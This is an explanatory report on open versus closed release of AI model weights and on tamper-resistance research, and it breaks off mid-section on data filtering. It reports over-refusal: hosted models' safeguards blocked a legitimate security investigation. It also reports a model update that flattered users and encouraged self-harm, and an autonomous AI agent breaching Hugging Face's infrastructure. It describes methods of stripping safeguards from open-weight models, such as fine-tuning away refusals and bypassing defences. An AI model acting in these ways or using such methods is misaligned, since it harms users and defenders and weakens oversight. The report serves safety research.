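# Technical Options Between Open and Closed Release of AI Models

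## What is gained and lost when a model's weights are published

A large language model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program shows the model some text, compares its guess about the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights so that later guesses improve. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it, so every developer has to decide who gets the file. Some keep it on their own servers, and others post it for anyone to download. A range of technical compromises exists between these two choices, a few backed by solid experiments and others that are mostly proposals.

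Training happens in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers then find it hard to remove. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and those added by fine-tuning usually leave the underlying knowledge in the model.

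Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service, such as a website or a programming interface (API), run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Few developers publish fully open models, which also come with their training data and code. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whom the institute interviewed for *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls weights without data "open distribution", because outsiders can run such a model but cannot check what went into it or study how the data shaped its behaviour. The difference matters less for misuse, because an attacker needs only the weights, so "open-weight" here includes fully open models.

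### Controls that end at the download

The company behind a closed model can add filters, which are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block what looks dangerous. Users can't switch these filters off because they run on the company's machines. Someone who has the weights can run the model without filters, even if the developer included some in the download. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accept in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially disable such filters. They still see some value in including them, because the filters help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies that build products on the model can use them ready-made.

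Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor misuse. All traffic to a closed service passes through the company's computers, so staff can look for patterns across conversations, close accounts and report what they learn to the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The company then used details of these operations to strengthen its safeguards. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, in which case the developer has no logs to check or accounts to close.

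A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in this way. A developer can also take a closed model offline entirely, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026 when a US export-control order forced it to. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, which slows the spread, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

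A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are published, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share models, lists more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated", a word for models altered so that they stop refusing. This is a count of search results, so it doesn't measure how many people use these models or for what, but it does show that altering models this way has long been a hobby.

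### What openness buys

Many users benefit from the developer's loss of control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, can fine-tune the model for its own work, and can rely on a version that no supplier will change or retire. AISI lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, along with safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of its own. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that running a model locally matters where a delay of a few tens of milliseconds is too long, as in a vehicle or a search-and-rescue drone.

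Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, and a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because V4-Pro also got less far into the network. But on separate tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* repeats a claim by the online bank Revolut that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

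Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If a handful of firms hold all the capable models, they decide who gets access and at what price. Landay adds that governments can pressure those firms, and sees the order against Anthropic's models as a preview. The order showed that closed models can be switched off, which is a strength of closed release but also what customers who depended on the models object to.

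A case from July 2026 illustrates several of these benefits. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's security team first tried to analyze the log with closed models through their commercial APIs. This required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on those machines.

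Some days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and for the test it had made them less likely to refuse such work.

Advocates of open weights often cite this case, and it supports their position, but less strongly than they sometimes suggest. A closed provider could fix the refusals by giving vetted security teams a version with looser filters, though only a locally run model solves the privacy problem. Hugging Face wrote that the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready in advance. The case is also evidence that closed models are not necessarily contained, since the attacking models were closed and their own developer was testing them.

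### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute over open weights became public that same month, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. It had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026), 77 by 27 July (PPC Land) and more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed early. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Axios, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

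The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many outsiders examining the models will find faults that a single company would miss. They also stress competition, cost and freedom from a single supplier.

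Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter. He disagreed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. In biology, he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He proposes mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

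Both camps have products to sell, and they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both accept that release is irreversible, but they dispute whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. The answer may well differ between hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix the same flaw, and biology, where no equivalent fix exists.

Some developers of open models have grown more careful too. Z.ai at first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to offer a model as a hosted service no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. The same document restated the company's commitment to openness. DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest one already available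 for download and with the leading closed models, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) describes. These comparisons are an attempt to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A dangerous model may add little risk if an equally dangerous one is already available online. The comparison with closed models is harder to interpret because those models still have filters and monitors.

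### Tampering, and the problem of measuring danger

Testing before release, which Amodei wants, has to account for later changes to the weights. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity, by fine-tuning or otherwise, in a way that weakens its safeguards. It can happen by accident, as when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service transcripts and weakens its refusals without noticing. Tamper resistance is the amount of tampering a safeguard withstands. Researchers measure it in training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), tokens of training text, computation or money, and the same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on the unit.

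A successful attack must produce a model that gives dangerous help and remains capable. Tampering can leave a model willing to answer harmful requests but too damaged to answer them usefully. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested for both conditions. It scored how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam of knowledge and reasoning. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 open-weight models in the main comparison, with compliance scores above 0.74, even though five of the models had defences designed to prevent such attacks. The models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, and the compliance scores don't measure whether the answers would actually help someone do serious harm.

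Testing directly whether a model has dangerous knowledge is difficult. A public exam on how to make a biological weapon would help the people it is meant to guard against, while a secret one would keep most researchers from using it or checking the results. Researchers therefore usually use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its first version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (later papers use 3,668). Specialists wrote the questions to cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms one component of the dangerous material, then removed anything sensitive. Each question offers four answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

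According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that misuse requires, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise treats Beam's results on the 408 chemistry questions as a measure of relevant knowledge, not a direct test of the ability to make or use chemical weapons. The link between harmless and dangerous knowledge holds for models that learned both in the ordinary way, but a developer who deliberately trains a model to score low might break that link and leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

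### Two families of options

One group of technical options changes what the weights contain. A developer can remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data (data filtering), train a finished model to lose particular knowledge (unlearning), or train it so that its refusals survive tampering. Any resulting protection is part of the weights, so every copy includes it.

The other family of options changes who gets access, to what, and when. Staged release widens access in steps, of which there can be many between a private test and a public download, and the developer makes a decision at each one. A developer can also release part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. These restrictions bind people only while the developer still holds something back. Tests on altered copies inform the decision in either family. After release, when prevention is no longer possible, tracing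 methods help find out where copies of the model went.

Four questions make it possible to compare such different things:

1. How much danger does the option remove? The fair measure is marginal risk, and for weights that anyone can alter, it has to include altered copies.
2. How much usefulness does it keep? Much knowledge serves both sides, above all in computer security, where a model that knows nothing of attacks is a poor defender.
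3. What does it cost to undo? This is the circumvention cost, what an attacker must spend to recover a useful dangerous capability, counting data and skill as well as computation.
4. Which benefits of openness survive? An arrangement may preserve outside research and still end privacy, or keep prices low while leaving one company in charge.

A filter that a developer ships alongside the weights stops a good deal of casual misuse, leaves the model as capable as before and takes nothing away from anyone who downloads it. However, removing the filter takes almost no effort.

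## Training a finished model to resist alteration

An attacker who has a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training in a handful of fine-tuning steps. Researchers have therefore tried to make refusals, or a model's ignorance of a dangerous subject, withstand more fine-tuning. Their methods start from a pretrained model, so a developer can add one without repeating pretraining. Dozens of these defences now exist, but nearly all have done badly in independent tests.

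### Why refusals come off so easily

In each training step, a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. It then uses the loss's gradient to find the direction to move the weights that lowers the loss fastest, and moves them slightly that way. Refusal training repeats this step on dangerous requests paired with refusals until a refusal becomes the most likely answer. This does not limit what later training can do. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer, so an attacker only has to make answering more likely than refusing.

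Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, express this as an inequality. If an attacker takes one small training step of size η, the forbidden ability grows by at most about

η · L · ‖g‖

where g is the part of the attacker's gradient that lies in the directions relevant to that ability, ‖g‖ is its length, and L is a constant for how sharply the ability responds to changes in the weights. Refusal training and most unlearning methods lower the ability at the moment of release. They put no limit on g, so two models can give identical answers on release day and then learn the forbidden material at very different speeds.

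The same researchers tested this on a small Qwen model with a set of invented authors. They used four unlearning methods to suppress answers about these authors, then fine-tuned each version in the same way on further facts about them. The versions treated with RMU, which came with the WMDP benchmark, and NPO, another common method, both looked well protected before the fine-tuning. Afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how readily the model reproduced the answers, the RMU version had risen from 0.032 to 0.257 and the NPO version from 0.112 to 0.326.

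### TAR: rehearsing the attack

A lasting safeguard has to control how the weights respond to training that hasn't happened yet. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, approach this by rehearsal. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), repeatedly attacks copies of the model during training and adjusts the original until its safeguard survives:

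1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, TAR uses an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on forbidden text towards random patterns. This first safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering.
2. The program simulates an attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the current weights for 64 steps, drawing on several kinds of attack so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one.
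3. It measures the safeguard at the end of the simulated attack, using a loss that is low if the safeguard has survived.
4. It works out which changes to the weights would lower that loss, and applies them to the original weights. Tracing the influence of each original weight through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift and ignores how the shift itself depends on the weights.
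5. In the same update it preserves ordinary ability. The model must still predict harmless text well, and its internal activity on that text must stay close to what it was at the start.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for 750 rounds when the target is dangerous knowledge and 100 rounds when it is refusals. The developer then discards the attacked copies and publishes the adjusted original. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

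a · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + b · P(θ)

Here T is the loss from step 3, E is the average over the simulated attacks, P is the loss from step 5, and the constants a and b set the balance between the two. For biology a was 4 and b was 1. The preservation term is

P(θ) = E[ M(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

where M is the usual loss for predicting a harmless text x, h is the model's internal activity on that text, and θ₀ is the set of weights from the end of step 1.

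The choice of T mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues used T to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fall again. They switched to maximising entropy, which trains the attacked model to spread its guesses about forbidden text as evenly as possible. After this change, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

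They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives average scores on WMDP, where guessing yields 25%, and how many points TAR lowered the model's score on a general exam that excluded related subjects.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General exam points lost with TAR |
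|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 11.7 |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 7.5 |

No earlier method for chat models had come close to this, and the result persuaded many people that the problem was tractable. But results varied widely around the averages. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% or lower, but six took it above 50%. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

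### Four templates

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences, including TAR, and found that their training objectives follow four templates. Each template adds something to the usual alignment loss A(θ), which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. The templates also use the harmful loss H(θ), which is low when the model readily gives harmful answers, and the capability loss C(θ), which is low when the model is good at ordinary tasks. In every case the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the whole expression.

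The first template aims for stability under bounded changes:

max over δ in Δ of A(θ + δ) + λ · C(θ)

The developer chooses a set Δ of changes and trains the model to keep its alignment loss low under even the worst of them. Vaccine, a 2024 method, applies the changes to the model's internal activations and trains it to keep refusing despite them. The model should then still refuse after small changes to its weights, but it may not after large ones, and the training objective covers only changes in Δ.

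The second template tries to remove harmful information:

A(θ) − β · H(θ) + α · R(θ)

The minus sign rewards a high harmful loss, and R penalises useful structure in the model's internal activity on harmful text. The standard example is RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), which pushes that activity towards random noise at each layer. This is meant to leave an attacker's gradient updates no useful structure to build on.

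Domenic Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, has since cast doubt on the reasoning behind this template. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even complete removal of information does not guarantee slow recovery. In one of its constructions, a final layer multiplies a set of internal features by zero. The output then reveals nothing about the dangerous subject, but the features remain intact, and in a special case a single training step restores the ability. How fast a model relearns depends on its gradients, which a measure of information at release doesn't capture.

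TAR belongs to the third template, simulated attack:

A(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ is the result of a simulated attack on θ

R can encode quite different goals for the attacked model. TAR aims to keep it ignorant or refusing, while CTRAP, from 2026, aims to make it useless. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

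The fourth template sets a trap without simulating anybody:

A(θ) + K(θ)

One approach makes a model get worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. In SEAM, for example, the developer trains the model so that its gradients for the two kinds of task point in opposite directions. An attacker who then trains the model to give harmful answers also damages its general ability.

Zloczower and colleagues call defences like CTRAP and SEAM "self-destructing", and those that try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour "anchoring". The phrase "self-destructing models" goes back to a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, but their method kept the harmful loss high, as TAR does, so it counts as anchoring in this scheme. The defender succeeds if the model loses its general capability along with its refusals, so testers have to measure capability throughout an attack.

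### Circuit breaking and gradient sealing

Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, works on internal activity too, so it is closest to the second template. The developer trains the model so that its activity on a harmful request points at right angles to where it pointed before. This is meant to interrupt the computation that would produce a harmful answer, however the request is worded. Models with this defence resist manipulative prompts well, but not tampering. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time after fine-tuning attacks, which is worse than the 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

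Gradient sealing, which Li, Wang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, directly targets the quantity g in their inequality. Penalising the gradient would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. They found a method that takes less by using the structure of Llama and Qwen models, in which many internal units act as gates. Each gate takes in a number u. When u is far below zero, the gate is almost shut and hardly any gradient passes through it.

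The method has three stages, which its designers call expose, localize and seal. First the developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material. Comparing the copy with the original shows which gates opened wider as the copy learned. The developer then throws the copy away, goes back to the original weights, and trains them with a penalty on the selected gates:

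S(θ) = average of max(0, u − τ)²

The threshold τ is negative. The penalty is zero for any gate below τ and grows with the square of the distance above τ. The full objective adds S to a term that suppresses forbidden answers and another that preserves ordinary ability. Like TAR, the method simulates an attack, but only once and only to find where to intervene.

The gains so far are modest. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, a model with sealed gates scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model, but a version with plain RMU scored almost the same, at 34.8%. RMU had failed in the TAR experiments, where the score rose to 64.9% on a different model and under mostly longer attacks, so the 125-step attack was probably mild.

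The tests on invented authors are even less encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues recorded the highest score an attack reached while the model kept at least 90% of its ordinary ability. When attacker and defender worked from different facts, sealing lowered this score from 50.1% to 27.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. On the largest Llama model, with 8 billion weights, sealing raised it from 53.7% to 86.2%. On the largest Qwen model, the score was above 98% with or without sealing.

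### When other people ran the tests

The first serious test of these defences, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2024. It repeated the original attacks, with small variations, on the protected models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released. Henderson, who had proposed the first self-destructing model, was a co-author.

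Random variation between runs was enough to overturn some results. The original RepNoise test had fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original tests. For each attack, the best of five runs raised the model's score on WMDP biology above 60%, close to its score before TAR. The attacks were more reliable with a standard training program instead of the creators' own, and with slightly different settings.

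The first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology, about what guessing would produce. Qi and colleagues raised the score above 45% without attacking the weights. They put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, let it answer freely, and had people or another model read off the answers. TAR's creators released a second version without this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

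Fine-tuning TAR on text that its creators had filtered to exclude the forbidden subject largely restored its WMDP score, and 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training on unrelated material can't teach a model something it doesn't know, so both methods must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Where TAR did resist fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues traced the effect to numerical instability in the first few steps, which makes it a fragile defense.

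They also criticised how the results were reported. Of the 28 attacks in the first version of the TAR paper, 20 were variations on one approach with one dataset. A type of attack that broke the safeguard accounted for only two of the 28, so it barely affected the average. An average helps in judging the risk of accidental damage, but an attacker will choose whichever attack works. The first version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the version that appeared at a conference in 2025 refers to hundreds of steps.

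*Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, itself reports in an appendix that a stronger attack defeats the method and that results depend heavily on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of a run. With one seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, but with another it failed in one pass at the same setting. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which introduces a newer defence called BECON, shows how misleading a single seed can be. Under one attack, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 with the first seed, much better than BECON's 27.5. With the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6.

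If small variations in an attack can break a defence, a fair test has to search through them, as TamperBench does. Hossain and colleagues paired each of 21 models with nine kinds of tampering, ran 40 trials with different settings for every pair, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a 10% cap on lost ability. The cap mattered because without it, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model had dropped from 59% to 18% on the general exam and would have been little help to anyone. Even with the cap, the search raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74.

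TAR was the only one of the five ready-made defences that visibly lowered the worst score, by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the general exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a defence based on circuit breaking, made the model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning (an average of 0.26 instead of 0.35) but no safer after malicious fine-tuning.

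Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the seven, including the self-destructing SDD, changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. Brief trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave worst scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so larger size doesn't seem to help.

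### Watching a defence wear down

These tests mostly compare a model before and after an attack. That misses something, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that covers the whole attack, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

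Safety at step t is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The two are multiplied at each step so that a model gets no credit for being safe at one moment and capable at another. In practice, both were measured every 100 steps over 500 steps. The reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they have evidently been divided by the length of the attack.

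Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, an undefended model, scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.358. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training much as Vaccine does, scored 0.321. An undefended model from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 series scored 0.316, and a circuit-breaking model scored 0.297. TAR came last with 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A model that guessed would get 75% of the WMDP questions wrong, so an error rate of almost 92% suggests that the TAR model had often stopped giving usable answers.

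The integral exposes that kind of collapse well, but it isolates tamper resistance less well, because a model with little biology knowledge to begin with gets a high safety score from the first step even if it has no resistance to tampering. Each test also used only 100 questions, so the small gaps in the middle of the ranking mean little. Plotting safety and capability separately throughout an attack is more informative.

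Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences from three of the four templates (the second was missing). They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and attacked every defended model at three strengths, which makes 72 runs. Each attack went three times through a fixed set of 9,000 harmful examples, taking 3,375 steps. The researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during each attack, and did the same with undefended models. They changed only the length of the attack, so that nobody could attribute a failure to a clever technique aimed at one particular defence.

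All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. On the same 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same period as in the undefended model. Under the strongest attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Vaccine on Llama 2 is perhaps the most discouraging case, because harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while capability also increased.

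One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains a model to stay stable when its weights change, concentrating on the safety examples it handles worst. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout every attack. But even before the attacks, the protected Zephyr scored only 0.425 on capability, against 0.664 for the undefended version, and under the strongest attack it ended at 0.378. On a Qwen model, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, and capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have got little use out of a model that weak, so the defence arguably partly worked there too.

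Each of the 72 runs used a single seed, and the experience with RepNoise is a reason not to read much into any one of them, though the overall pattern is harder to dismiss. It is also unknown whether VAA would have protected Zephyr through a longer attack, since this attack too was limited, in this case to three passes.

### The defender moves first

A developer might respond by training the defence for longer or by simulating longer attacks. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this can't work in general, because the developer must commit to a defence before the attack and can't change it after publishing it. The attacker then has as much time as necessary to study the weights, decide how long to train, and start again from a clean copy whenever an attempt fails. If the developer has prepared for 64 training steps, or for 5,000, the attacker can use more.

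All four templates offer limited protection. One resists changes only up to a certain size, one relies on the features present when training ended, one prepares the model for a short rehearsed attack, and one links harmful behaviour to harmless behaviour in a way that further training may undo. Once the weights are public, nobody maintains the protection. A useful defence would have to withstand attacks well beyond the attack budget its designers prepared for, and so far only occasional results, such as VAA on Zephyr, suggest that this is possible.

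Defenders of these safeguards reply that delay has value even if every safeguard eventually fails. People buy safes with a TL-15 rating, for example, which can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues use this example to urge developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands and for how long, and they accept that existing methods may make attacks more expensive in some cases. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise assumed an attacker with a limited budget, reasoning that someone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining would simply train a model without safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly describes the field's aim as making the cost of removing safeguards closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning.

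This standard is reasonable, but current methods fall far short of it and may delay an attacker by only an afternoon. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred training steps when people other than their creators test them. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

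An attack also takes skill, which a count of steps doesn't measure. A defence that forces an attacker to try many settings and understand why some fail will deter some people who could easily afford the computation. This advantage may not last. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once attackers have a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance comes down to cost.

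The case for delaying alteration is stronger when nobody is attacking. TamperBench includes a weak version of one attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples, which is closer to what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on carelessly assembled data. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this weak attack. It cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. The same tuning made almost no difference against the full-strength attack, where harmfulness was 0.82 or more. A developer who wants to protect honest customers from accidents could therefore benefit from these methods, provided that the model's loss of ability is tolerable.

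*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning remain brittle against tampering that requires no training. For dangerous knowledge, filtering the pretraining data is a stronger baseline. The Singapore Consensus reports that it gives more than ten times the tamper resistance of methods applied after pretraining, although Rosati and colleagues dispute how much of that advantage comes from the model lacking the knowledge.

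## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most defences that developers add to a finished model leave its dangerous knowledge in the weights, so fairly short fine-tuning can make it accessible again. With data filtering, the developer removes text on the dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, but pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model, and a developer who finds a fault in the filter afterwards may have to repeat it.

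### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge by undoing the suppression, and even training on harmless text can be enough, as Qi and colleagues found with TAR and RepNoise. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to supply enough good material and train the model on it for long enough. The main obstacle is then getting the data and expertise rather than the computation.

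If this reasoning is right, fine-tuning on unrelated text should restore suppressed knowledge but not missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by fine-tuning several models on ordinary Wikipedia articles and measuring their scores on the biology part of WMDP. A model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles internal activity on forbidden subjects, quickly lost its protection, but the scores of models trained on filtered data did not rise.

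The argument has a gap, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still learn it quickly, as Rosati and colleagues proved in general terms. A model with a good knowledge of ordinary biology already has the vocabulary and many of the concepts that the dangerous material builds on, so only experiments can establish how much leaving that material out would slow the model in learning it later.

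### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public experiment of this kind. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, carried it out with AISI and the University of Oxford, and the team presented a revised version of *Deep Ignorance* (2026) at a machine-learning conference. The target was the proxy knowledge that WMDP tests in biology. The creators of WMDP had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep. The pipeline has four stages:

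1. **Keyword list.** Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, went through 15,231 of the proxy papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. After a second round of refinement the list had about 6,000 terms. A program then searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** A much smaller language model, ModernBERT-Large, processed the flagged documents and gave each a probability of being about the proxy subjects. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled ones were scientific papers, so the team also used Llama models to rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams and to label a sample of web pages.
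3. **Removal.** The program deleted every document whose probability exceeded a threshold. The usual threshold was 0.0105, so an estimated chance of little more than 1% was enough for deletion. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete everything the keyword list flags.
4. **Training from scratch.** Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Models with filtered data went through some documents twice to reach the same total. Everything else was identical, so the team could attribute differences between the models to the filter.

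The "strong filter" used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak filter" was the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

Filtering added very little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimated the cost of training with the formula

C = 8.32 · P · D

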